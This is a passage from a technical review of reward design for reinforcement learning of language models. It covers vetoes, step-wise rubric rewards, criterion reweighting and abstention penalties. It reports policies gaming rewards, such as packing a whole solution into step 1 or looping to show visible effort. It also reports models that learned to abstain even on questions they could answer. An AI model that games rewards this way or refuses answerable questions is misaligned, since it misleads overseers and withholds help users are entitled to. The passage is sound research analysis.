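Under a veto, a single false alarm cancels a clean answer's entire reward. Suppose the judge wrongly reports each pitfall in 5% of clean answers, and that these mistakes are independent. With four pitfalls to check, the veto cancels the reward for 18.5% of clean answers, and with eight, 33.7%. If the pitfalls instead carried penalties that added up to 0.4, the same mistakes would lower a clean answer's reward by only 0.02 on average, however many pitfalls there were.

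An error rate of 5% is realistic even for a specially trained judge. Yu and colleagues' judge gave the right verdict on 95.0% of criteria but, with about three criteria per answer, got every verdict right for only 87.3% of answers. Tian and colleagues' judge has a further handicap, because it receives the answer and the criterion but not the image. Their veto is not triggered when a judge call fails or returns unreadable output, but it is triggered by a clear but mistaken verdict.

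The constraint may also be wrong. Li, Song and colleagues normally find exploits by comparing the policy's best answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the resulting decisions, but with only 67.1% when the judge had no reference answer. Training with these less reliable decisions lowered the InfoBench score from 82.9 to 77.4, below the 81.2 reached with ordinary rubrics. On Arena-Hard, training with them still beat ordinary rubrics, by 4.4 to 2.0. The researchers did not test the unreliable constraints without a veto, so some of the harm could have come from the constraints rather than the veto.

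### When partial progress earns nothing

Like a floor, a veto gives the same reward to an answer with one fault and an answer with five, so a policy that removes four of the five faults gains nothing. An all-or-nothing reward has this problem with every criterion. If a policy produces a perfect answer 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain only zeros and lead to no update. *AdvancedIF* started from a success rate of 51.4%, at which fewer than 1% of such groups would receive identical rewards. Strict rules therefore suit a policy that already succeeds fairly often. In ProRubric with a single group, about two thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards, close to the share in the 5% example. This version still matched the full method on appropriateness, but its coverage was 1.5 points lower.

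Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a compromise that reduces credit gradually. They draw a graph of which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should depend on whether the facts are right. A penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice in the first place. For a criterion that depends on one other, the adjusted score is

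adjusted score = own score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where q is the adjusted score of the other criterion and λ is the share of credit that remains if that criterion fails completely. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether a criterion applies at all. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. Its evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A hard gate, which treats the prerequisite as simply failed, would reduce it to 0.

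Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on the same rubrics, three times for each rule, and the scores on medical, writing and legal tasks were averaged.

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum with both models, probably because it also removed credit that the answers deserved. In human-labelled cases, it kept only 23% of the credit whose prerequisites were met, while the gradual version kept 65%. This gate was unusually harsh, so the comparison does not show that every veto does worse than a sum. A veto for one clearly defined and dangerous fault would discard much less valid credit.

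## Assigning bonuses and penalties to reasoning steps, compared with accuracy alone

GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in the answer, whatever rule combines the verdicts. Training therefore makes sound steps in a failed solution less likely along with the mistake that follows them, and reinforces wrong steps when the solution still ends correctly. A judge can reduce this problem by also reporting which step each verdict concerns. In mathematics, training on such step-by-step verdicts has beaten training on accuracy alone by 3.5 to 5.3 points, and a policy whose only rubric items were penalties gained nearly as much.

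### Good steps in failed solutions

Xie and colleagues measured how often whole-answer rewards credit wrong steps or penalise right ones. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, with its extended thinking mode switched off, and had a language model check every step. Half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in these solutions were wrong. In solutions with an incorrect final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

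The 49.9% probably overstates how much good work an accuracy reward discourages. The judge had instructions to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that carries an earlier mistake forward without adding a new one counts as right. The judge also found no wrong step in 18 of the 609 incorrect solutions, so it probably missed some mistakes.

### Suggest, Pitfall and Bonus items

The method that Xie and colleagues propose uses rubrics with three kinds of item. Suggest items reward the steps of a standard solution, Bonus items reward an unusually elegant or efficient idea, and Pitfall items penalise a known mistake. One problem in their dataset gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy), which is 10. Its rubric contains:

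- three Suggest items, for multiplying the two equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting the 2
- one Pitfall item, for expanding the product wrongly, for example by leaving out the 2
- one Bonus item, for finding the value without solving for x or y

To write the rubrics, GPT-5 first solved each problem several times. Its solutions were sorted into correct and flawed ones by checking them against the known answer, and GPT-5 then listed the differences between the two groups. The pitfalls can therefore draw on mistakes that a model made, though a much smaller policy may make different ones. Across the 16,560 problems, each rubric has on average 4.6 Suggest items, 1.3 Pitfall items and 0.7 Bonus items, plus a check of the final answer.

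The budgets are 0.8 for Suggest items, −1.0 for Pitfall items and 1.0 for Bonus items, each split equally among the items of that kind. In the example, each of the three Suggest items adds 0.27, the single pitfall subtracts 1.0 and the single bonus adds 1.0. The elegant shortcut therefore adds more than the three standard steps combined.

### From a verdict to the tokens of one step

The policy has to write its solution in numbered steps. For each rubric item, the judge reports whether the item applies and which step it concerns, and the method adds up the points for each step. It then uses GRPO's advantage formula to normalise each step's total against the totals for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. The result is an offset applied only to that step's tokens. If the judge has linked rubric items to step 3 in only one rollout, the offset is zero because there is nothing to compare.

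This normalisation removes much of the budgets' effect. Their overall size cancels out, as it does for whole answers. Only their ratio matters, and only on steps where items of different kinds fall together. If a step has only Pitfall items, for example, the size of the Pitfall budget makes no difference there.

Comparing steps by number also assumes that step 2 does roughly the same job in every solution. If one rollout expands the product in step 2 and another does so in step 1, their second steps do different work, but the method still compares them. Omissions are also hard to penalise, because a missing step has no tokens. The judge can report that an item belongs to no step, but then the omission lowers no step's reward.

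### Keeping accuracy separate from the rubric

The step offset does not replace the accuracy reward. Each token receives

token advantage = outcome advantage + step offset

GRPO's usual formula computes the outcome advantage from the outcome reward, a tenth of which is for correct formatting and the rest for accuracy. Xie and colleagues call this a decoupled estimator because the rubric points are not included in the mean or standard deviation of the outcome rewards.

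Four invented solutions to the example problem show what this changes. For simplicity, suppose each solution has two steps and the rubric contains only the pitfall and one Suggest item, worth 0.4, for each step.

- Solution A expands the product correctly and reaches 10.
- Solution B leaves out the 2 in step 1, but recalculates in step 2 and reaches 10.
- Solution C expands correctly, then adds 2 instead of subtracting it and gives 14.
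- Solution D leaves out the 2 and gives 12.

| Solution | Points, step 1 | Points, step 2 | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, points added to accuracy first | Decoupled, step 1 | Decoupled, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1 | +1.41 | +2 | +2 |
| B (correct) | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C (wrong) | +0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| D (wrong) | −1.0 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −2 | −2 |

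With accuracy alone, GRPO reinforces B's faulty expansion and discourages C's correct one. First adding the rubric points to the accuracy reward gives B and C the same total, 0.4, which is also the group mean, so the policy learns nothing from either. The decoupled version reinforces B's good second step and discourages C's bad one, while leaving both first steps alone.

In the example, good and bad first steps differ by 1.4 points and good and bad second steps by only 0.4, but normalisation makes the offsets +1 and −1 in both cases.

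The offset that Xie and colleagues describe as bounded can still be larger than the outcome advantage. In a group of eight solutions, the offset can reach 2.65 in either direction, but if seven are correct, each correct one has an outcome advantage of only +0.38. A correct solution that is the only one to trigger a pitfall at some step could get −2.65 for that step, which would make the tokens in that step much less likely. This is desirable if the step is wrong, but the same thing happens if the judge flags a sound step by mistake.

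They also argue that no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, but this is too strong because a step that earns undeserved points still gets a positive offset. The separation only ensures that those points cannot change any solution's outcome advantage.

### Results against accuracy alone

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on their 16,560 problems for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and the open model GPT-OSS-20B as judge. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO. Among other changes, it avoids groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

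| Training | Reward | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO | Accuracy | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| DAPO | Accuracy | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Method of Gunjal and colleagues | Whole-answer rubric | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric | Accuracy and step offsets | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The step-wise policies beat GRPO by about 14 points, but most of that lead comes from DAPO's settings, which the step-wise runs used. DAPO is the fairer baseline because the step-wise runs differ from it only in the reward. They beat DAPO by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger, while the whole-answer rubric beat it by only 1.7 and 0.8 points.

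For the smaller model, the gains were larger on benchmarks whose solutions had more steps. Xie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the number of steps and the improvement over whole-answer rubrics, but this is based on only six benchmarks and may be a coincidence. The larger model does not fit the pattern. It improved by 6.6 points on Minerva, the benchmark with the shortest solutions, and by less than a point on four of the others.

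Step-wise rewards brought little gain over accuracy alone in programming. With unit tests as the accuracy reward, the step-wise policy beat DAPO by 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench, 0.2 on HumanEval+ and 0.03 on TACO, but scored 0.7 points lower on MBPP+.

### Penalties alone, bonuses alone

Xie and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with one kind of item at a time. The score for accuracy alone is again DAPO's 67.26.

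| Items in the rubric | Whole-answer reward | Step-wise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | 68.53 | 71.39 |
| Pitfall only | 67.69 | 71.97 |
| Bonus only | 68.00 | 70.89 |
| All three | 68.96 | 72.53 |

Pitfalls added only 0.4 points to the accuracy baseline when applied to the whole answer, but 4.7 points when applied to single steps. This comparison is more direct evidence about penalties than the experiments on budgets and vetoes. The small gain for whole answers is similar to the result of Gunjal and colleagues, who found that removing their pitfalls changed nothing.

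A possible reason is that a whole-answer penalty falls mostly on solutions that the accuracy reward already marks as failures. In a check of 100 training solutions, incorrect solutions triggered 24.2% of their pitfalls and correct ones only 2.5%. A step-wise penalty also indicates where the mistake occurred.

But no run removed just one kind of item, so the experiment does not show what penalties add to a rubric that already has bonuses. The full rubric beat pitfalls alone by 0.6 points, and the three single-category runs were within 1.1 points of each other. These gaps are smaller than the effect of changing the judge, which lowered the full method's score from 72.53 to 70.86 with one alternative judge and to 71.00 with another.

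### What the other ablations changed

Without the normalisation across rollouts, training collapsed and the average score was 56.76. Items that every solution satisfied produced a large positive reward, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into step 1, which then received all the points. Requiring numbered steps did not improve accuracy by itself, since DAPO scored 67.85 without them.

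Merging accuracy and rubric points into one score before assigning it to steps lowered the average only slightly, from 72.53 to 72.06. Most of the advantage over whole-answer rubrics therefore seems to come from assigning points to steps, and little from keeping accuracy and rubric points separate.

The judge often chose the wrong step. On 664 rubric items, it agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time about whether an item applied. When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Even with a 4-billion-parameter judge, assigning bonuses and penalties to steps gave a better result than applying rubrics to whole answers, so the method can tolerate many misplaced bonuses and penalties.

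### Did the reasoning improve?

Xie and colleagues had a language model check every step of one solution to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The share of correct steps rose from 60.8% before training to 80.8% after training with whole-answer rubrics and 85.2% after training with step-wise rubrics. The share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 13.3% to 34.5% and 46.7%, respectively.

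These numbers are too small to show that correct answers became better reasoned. All 14 correct answers from the step-wise policy had only correct steps, but so did every correct answer from the untrained model. For whole-answer rubrics, the figure was 10 of 12. Most of the rise reflects more correct answers. The check also left out the policy trained on accuracy alone, so it cannot show whether step-wise rewards improve reasoning more than an accuracy reward does.

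A larger sample of 960 solutions showed a clearer change. Xie and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it repeated headings or paragraphs, or contained more than 20 phrases of self-correction. By this measure, 48.1% of solutions looped after training with whole-answer rubrics and 26.5% after training with step-wise ones. In one case, the policy trained on whole-answer rubrics corrected itself 63 times and ran out of space without giving an answer. Xie and colleagues attribute the looping to whole-answer rubrics rewarding visible effort. But 56.8% of the untrained model's solutions also looped, mostly without self-correction phrases, and the comparison again omits accuracy-only training.

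### Separate accounting without steps

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested decoupling in *PAPO* without assigning bonuses or penalties to steps. Their judge marks the reasoning in each whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. The first part of the advantage comes from accuracy, as usual. The second part compares the marks of correct solutions with each other and is zero for incorrect solutions.

The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Rewarding accuracy alone gave a best score of 46.3%. Multiplying accuracy by the mark gave 46.7%, and the decoupled version gave 51.3%. When the second part compared all solutions instead of only the correct ones, the score was 49.6%. When the mark was the only reward, solutions kept getting longer and accuracy fell to 2.4%.

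Tan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to groups in which every solution is correct, where an accuracy reward provides no learning signal. This explains the lead over accuracy alone, but not the lead over multiplication, which gives the same advantages as the decoupled version in such groups. The two methods differ in groups with both correct and wrong solutions. Suppose two solutions are correct, with marks of 1 and 0.5, and two are wrong. Multiplication gives advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, while the decoupled version gives +2, 0, −1 and −1, which widens the gap between the two correct solutions.

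Two control experiments suggest that the content of the marks matters. Random marks led to lower accuracy than no marks, and rewarding length among correct solutions raised accuracy briefly before it fell to 40.5%. Tan and colleagues also compared the decoupled policy's reasoning with that of the policy trained on accuracy alone, which the step-wise study did not do. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of the decoupled policy's solutions included an explicit check of the work, compared with 22.7% for accuracy alone. The judge may favour such checks whether or not they help, but the higher accuracy makes it likely that at least some were useful.

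The gains held for larger models and across three training runs per model. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 2.1 points higher with 3 billion parameters, 3.6 points higher with 7 billion and 4.9 points higher with 14 billion. This rubric has no separate bonuses or pitfalls, so the results support the separate accounting but not any particular way of dividing the points.

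### CriPO: protecting the good parts of a low-scoring answer

Health advice and other open-ended answers often have no numbered steps. In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the relevant words instead. They start from an example with four criteria, worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | First and third | 4 | −0.23 |
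| 3 | Second and third | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | First | 3 | −1.15 |

Both answers that meet the third criterion have negative advantages, so GRPO makes the content that earned the point less likely. Xia and colleagues call such a criterion suppressed. No answer meets the fourth criterion, so it is unexplored and GRPO cannot teach it. When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues, more than 25% of prompts had a suppressed criterion. On scientific questions, the share was 6% to 8%. Unexplored criteria were more common and affected at least 70% of prompts.

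Some suppression happens by chance because the groups are small. Meeting the third criterion still adds a point, so the policy should tend to learn to meet it over many groups. But with only eight rollouts per prompt, differences in scores on the other criteria can outweigh that point.

To find the words behind a suppressed criterion, CriPO shows the policy its own low-scoring answer and tells it to remove whatever meets the criterion. It then calculates the probability of each token of the original answer under this instruction. Tokens with a probability below 10% are probably the ones that the instruction would remove. CriPO selects at most ten of them per answer and changes their negative advantage to zero if some answer with a positive advantage already meets the same criterion, or to +0.1 if none does. In the example, the selected tokens in answers 2 and 3 would get +0.1, while the rest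 of each answer would keep its −0.23.

For unexplored criteria, CriPO shows the policy its best answer and the criteria it missed. It then trains the policy to imitate the resulting token probabilities without this help.

The next table gives average scores on five medical and scientific benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as judge. GRPO here uses a whole-answer rubric reward. Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on accuracy alone.

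| Method | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.1 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with help for unexplored criteria | 47.7 | 62.1 |
| Full CriPO | 48.3 | 63.6 |

Protecting suppressed criteria added 0.6 and 1.5 points, less than helping with unexplored ones did. In another test with the larger model, Xia and colleagues protected the same number of tokens, chosen at random. This removed nearly all the benefit on the medical questions, where random tokens scored 61.6, compared with 61.4 without protection and 63.1 with the selected tokens. On HealthBench, random tokens scored 65.1, compared with 64.2 without protection and 65.6 with the selected tokens, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right tokens.

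The choice of tokens is rough. Punctuation and formatting made up 44.3% of the chosen tokens, and words with medical or other factual content only 21.5%. Protecting these tokens also made answers longer. At the end of training on medical questions, answers averaged about 1,290 tokens with the protection and 830 without it.

CriPO is poorly suited to many pitfall criteria. In its training data, these criteria are phrased positively, so an answer meets one by avoiding a fault, and it may contain no token that shows this. In one case, the criterion rewarded an answer for not naming a particular wrong diagnosis. The answer met the criterion, but CriPO identified no tokens to protect.

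### POW3R: moving weight to criteria that can teach the policy

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, keep the advantage of the whole answer and change the weights of the criteria. They sampled answers to 1,300 prompts from two untrained models. Between 17% and 26% of criteria were met by every answer to a prompt, and between 20% and 33% were met by none. Criteria with high weights were about as likely as others to be met by every answer or by none.

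The POW3R method gives more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differ most. Suppose three equally weighted criteria in one category apply to the overdose question, and the policy gives 16 answers. Eight explain how naloxone works, 15 avoid saying that the person can safely stay alone, and all 16 name naloxone. POW3R measures how much the verdicts on each criterion vary, compares this with the category average, and limits the resulting factor to between 0.67 and 1.5. The factors for the three criteria, in that order, move gradually towards 1.50, 0.98 and 0.67. Each category's total weight stays the same.

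Criteria such as "names naloxone" already have no effect under GRPO, which also cancels any change of scale, so reducing their weight does not help by itself. But POW3R changes the balance between the other two criteria, and it gives more influence to categories in which few criteria vary.

In the example, the explanation ends up counting about one and a half times as much as avoiding the dangerous claim, because the claim is rare. Designers may want a serious fault to count for more, and they would then have to give it a higher starting weight.

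Tyagi and colleagues compared four rewards on 500 difficult HealthBench conversations and averaged the scores over three training runs. The all-or-nothing reward is the closest of the four to an accuracy reward. The reward with equal categories gives every category the same budget.

| Policy | No training | All-or-nothing | Plain sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
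| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The policies learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, as expected when fewer than 5% of answers are perfect at the start. Comparing the plain sum with equal categories is a rare direct test of category budgets, because under GRPO the two rewards differ only in how much weight each category receives. Equal budgets raised the score by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and by 0.8 to 0.9 on a second dataset of questions about images. POW3R's changing weights added another 0.8 to 2.2 points across the two datasets.

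The categories in this test are qualities such as completeness, and each can contain both wanted features and faults. For training, Tyagi and colleagues converted HealthBench's penalties into credit for avoiding faults. The experiment therefore supports balancing the categories but does not show how large a separate budget for penalties should be. The researchers also did not report whether the policies committed fewer of the penalised faults.

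POW3R also learned faster. With a 4-billion-parameter model on the image questions, it passed a score of 46% at step 83, compared with step 249 for the plain sum and step 332 for equal categories. These figures are approximate because Tyagi and colleagues tested the policies only every 83 steps.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, found a similar but modest benefit from POW3R. Its own method, which can estimate from a criterion's wording how difficult the criterion is and how well it separates answers, beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R led GRPO by about 0.9 points.

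## Penalising wrong answers so that the model learns when to abstain

The penalties discussed so far apply to particular faults in an answer. A reward can also penalise the whole answer for being wrong, and a policy can avoid that penalty without learning anything new by saying "I don't know". Whether it learns to abstain on the right questions depends on the size of the penalty, the difficulty of the training questions and the way GRPO scales rewards.

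### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns r and a wrong answer loses λ. If the policy would answer a question correctly with probability q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is more than r when

q > (λ + r) / (1 + λ)

With r = 0 and λ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, this threshold rises to 75%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which uses this reward with r = 0, recommends choosing λ by how serious a mistake would be, for example 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A λ of 100 puts the threshold at 99%.

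An accuracy reward sets both λ and r to zero, so the threshold is zero too. A blind guess among four options receives an average reward of 0.25, while an abstention receives zero. In GRPO, an accuracy reward never reinforces abstaining, because an abstention gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, which is negative if any rollout in the group is correct and zero if none is.

GRPO cancels shifts and changes of scale in the rewards, so only the confidence threshold for answering matters. Rewards of 1, 0 and −3 for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer train the policy the same way as 1, 0.5 and −1.

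| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

### TruthRL: two reward levels against three

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-level reward, which gives 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, with a three-level reward that gives abstentions 0 instead. Under GRPO, the two-level reward is equivalent to an accuracy reward. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, both get −1, so the policy learns nothing from that group. The three-level reward gives the abstention a positive advantage and the wrong answer a negative one.

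They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets. Their main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which they call hallucinations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents.

| Training reward | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: truthfulness | Average: correct | Average: wrong | Average: truthfulness |
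|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 5.3 | 37.7 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| Two levels | 60.3 | 39.5 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| Three levels | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

On average, the three-level reward produced 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the two-level reward, but also 7.8 points fewer correct ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Comparing the two on truthfulness gives the three-level reward an advantage, because truthfulness is exactly what it rewards.

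Without documents, the two-level reward made Qwen2.5-7B less truthful. Its correct answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6%, but its wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6% because it stopped abstaining. With the three-level reward, the model gave 18.6% correct answers and 12.9% wrong ones.

Most abstentions were on hard questions. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-level Llama policy abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-level policy answered nearly all of them wrongly. Changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 cut the abstention rate from 24.0% to 15.4%, and changing it to 0.5 raised the rate to 33.7%. Both changes lowered truthfulness, to 30.8 and 34.7 respectively.

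### Varying the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four abstention rewards with λ = 1. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives percentages of answers and the threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
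|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, the threshold for answering equals the success rate of a blind guess, so abstaining gained nothing over guessing, and neither policy abstained. As the reward rose, Qwen abstained gradually more often, while Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% in one step before it stopped answering altogether.

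Before training, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly when it could abstain. Training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining cut wrong answers by 17.0 points to 10.3%, but it also cut correct answers by 17.4 points to 48.0%. The untrained model's wrong answers were higher, at 32.5%, on a test without the option to abstain, so that figure is not a like-for-like baseline. The reward favours giving up correct answers to avoid wrong ones because, at a 65% threshold, a wrong answer loses nearly twice as much as a correct answer gains, compared with abstaining. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be chance.

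The same approach failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its answers before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained policy never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by training it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of problems, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the policy that never abstained. Wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%.

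### How a policy stops answering

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls what happened to Granite the abstention trap. The paper reports it in Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the rewards of *TruthRL* on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without retrieved documents. When each update used 64 questions, the policy collapsed in stages and was soon abstaining on every question.

1. Early in training, the policy gets many questions wrong and occasionally abstains. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards of −1 and 0 give the wrong answers an advantage of −0.58 and the abstentions +1.73.
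2. The exact reward for abstaining makes no difference in such a group. Any value above the reward for a wrong answer gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.
3. Groups that contain correct answers can push the other way. With λ = 1 and r = 0, abstaining gets a negative advantage if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. But Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that directly affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common.
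4. The policy abstains more often, and on more questions. Once every rollout in a group abstains, the group produces no update. The policy also no longer produces the correct answers that would show it when answering pays.

These stages explain why a policy abstains on questions it usually gets wrong, but they don't fully explain why it also abstains on questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, based on how training on one question affects the others.

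Suppose half the training questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have 20%. With r = 0 and λ = 4.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of a correct answer is above 82%, so the best policy answers only the easier half. The average reward for answering is 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. If training could adjust the probability of answering separately for each question, the policy would learn the right decision for each. But the same parameters affect that probability for all questions, and the hard questions lower it much more strongly than the easy ones raise it. In simulations with these two kinds of question, the best policy answered up to 46.9% of questions, and the trained one answered none.

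Training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages movement away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that in their model the penalty does not prevent this. If p is the probability of answering, the reward and the KL penalty both affect the policy's tendency to answer in proportion to p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, both effects are about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5, so the policy keeps abstaining almost every time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

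Che and colleagues then tested this on real models, with training questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward. On 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The pressure to abstain therefore came from the hard questions and spread to the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also largely stopped answering within ten updates, but started again after more than 6,000.

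These experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse does not depend on that step. The division causes a separate problem when answers become rare. When only one of eight rollouts answers, its advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, whatever λ is. This makes the effective penalty 1 and the threshold 50%, even if the designer intended 90%.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found similarly abrupt behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems with numerical answers. With penalties below a critical value, the policy abstained on 1% to 3% of problems, about as often as before training, and still answered most of the problems on which abstaining would have earned a higher reward. At four times the critical value, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. It abstained selectively only when the penalty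 was slightly above the critical value, on 11% of the harder problems and 1% of the others.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues show that the collapse they describe requires a training set on which answering every question would lose reward. They suggest that the training questions in *TruthRL* may not have met this condition, especially with retrieved documents. As a rough check, the next table uses published figures to compare each untrained model's accuracy on the test questions it chose to answer with the threshold set by the reward it was later trained on.

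| Model and questions | Accuracy before training | Threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 50% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 48% | 37.5% | 7% |
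| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 48% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 71% | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 71% | 65% | 41% |

Policies that started above the threshold kept answering most questions, and the only complete collapse in the table started far below it. Part of this pattern is desirable, since a less accurate model should abstain more. But Qwen2.5-7B abstained too often on Natural Questions, where its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In the two CRAG rows without documents, the policies started below the threshold but did not collapse.

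Batch size alone cannot explain the difference. Wei and colleagues also used 64 questions per update, with the same learning rate and KL penalty as Gao and colleagues, but different questions and prompts.

The same explanation fits a collapse reported in *TruthRL*. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with simple rules for matching answers, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. Such rules reject correct answers with unexpected wording. If they accept only 60% of correct answers, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the real chance of being right exceeds 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If they accept fewer than half, abstaining always has the higher expected reward.

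Training need not collapse even when answering never earns more than abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 to any response that does not contradict retrieved documents and 0 to any that does. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1, and the threshold is 100%. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Chen and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the correct answers. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which may have ended it before a collapse.

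### Adapting the reward to the question

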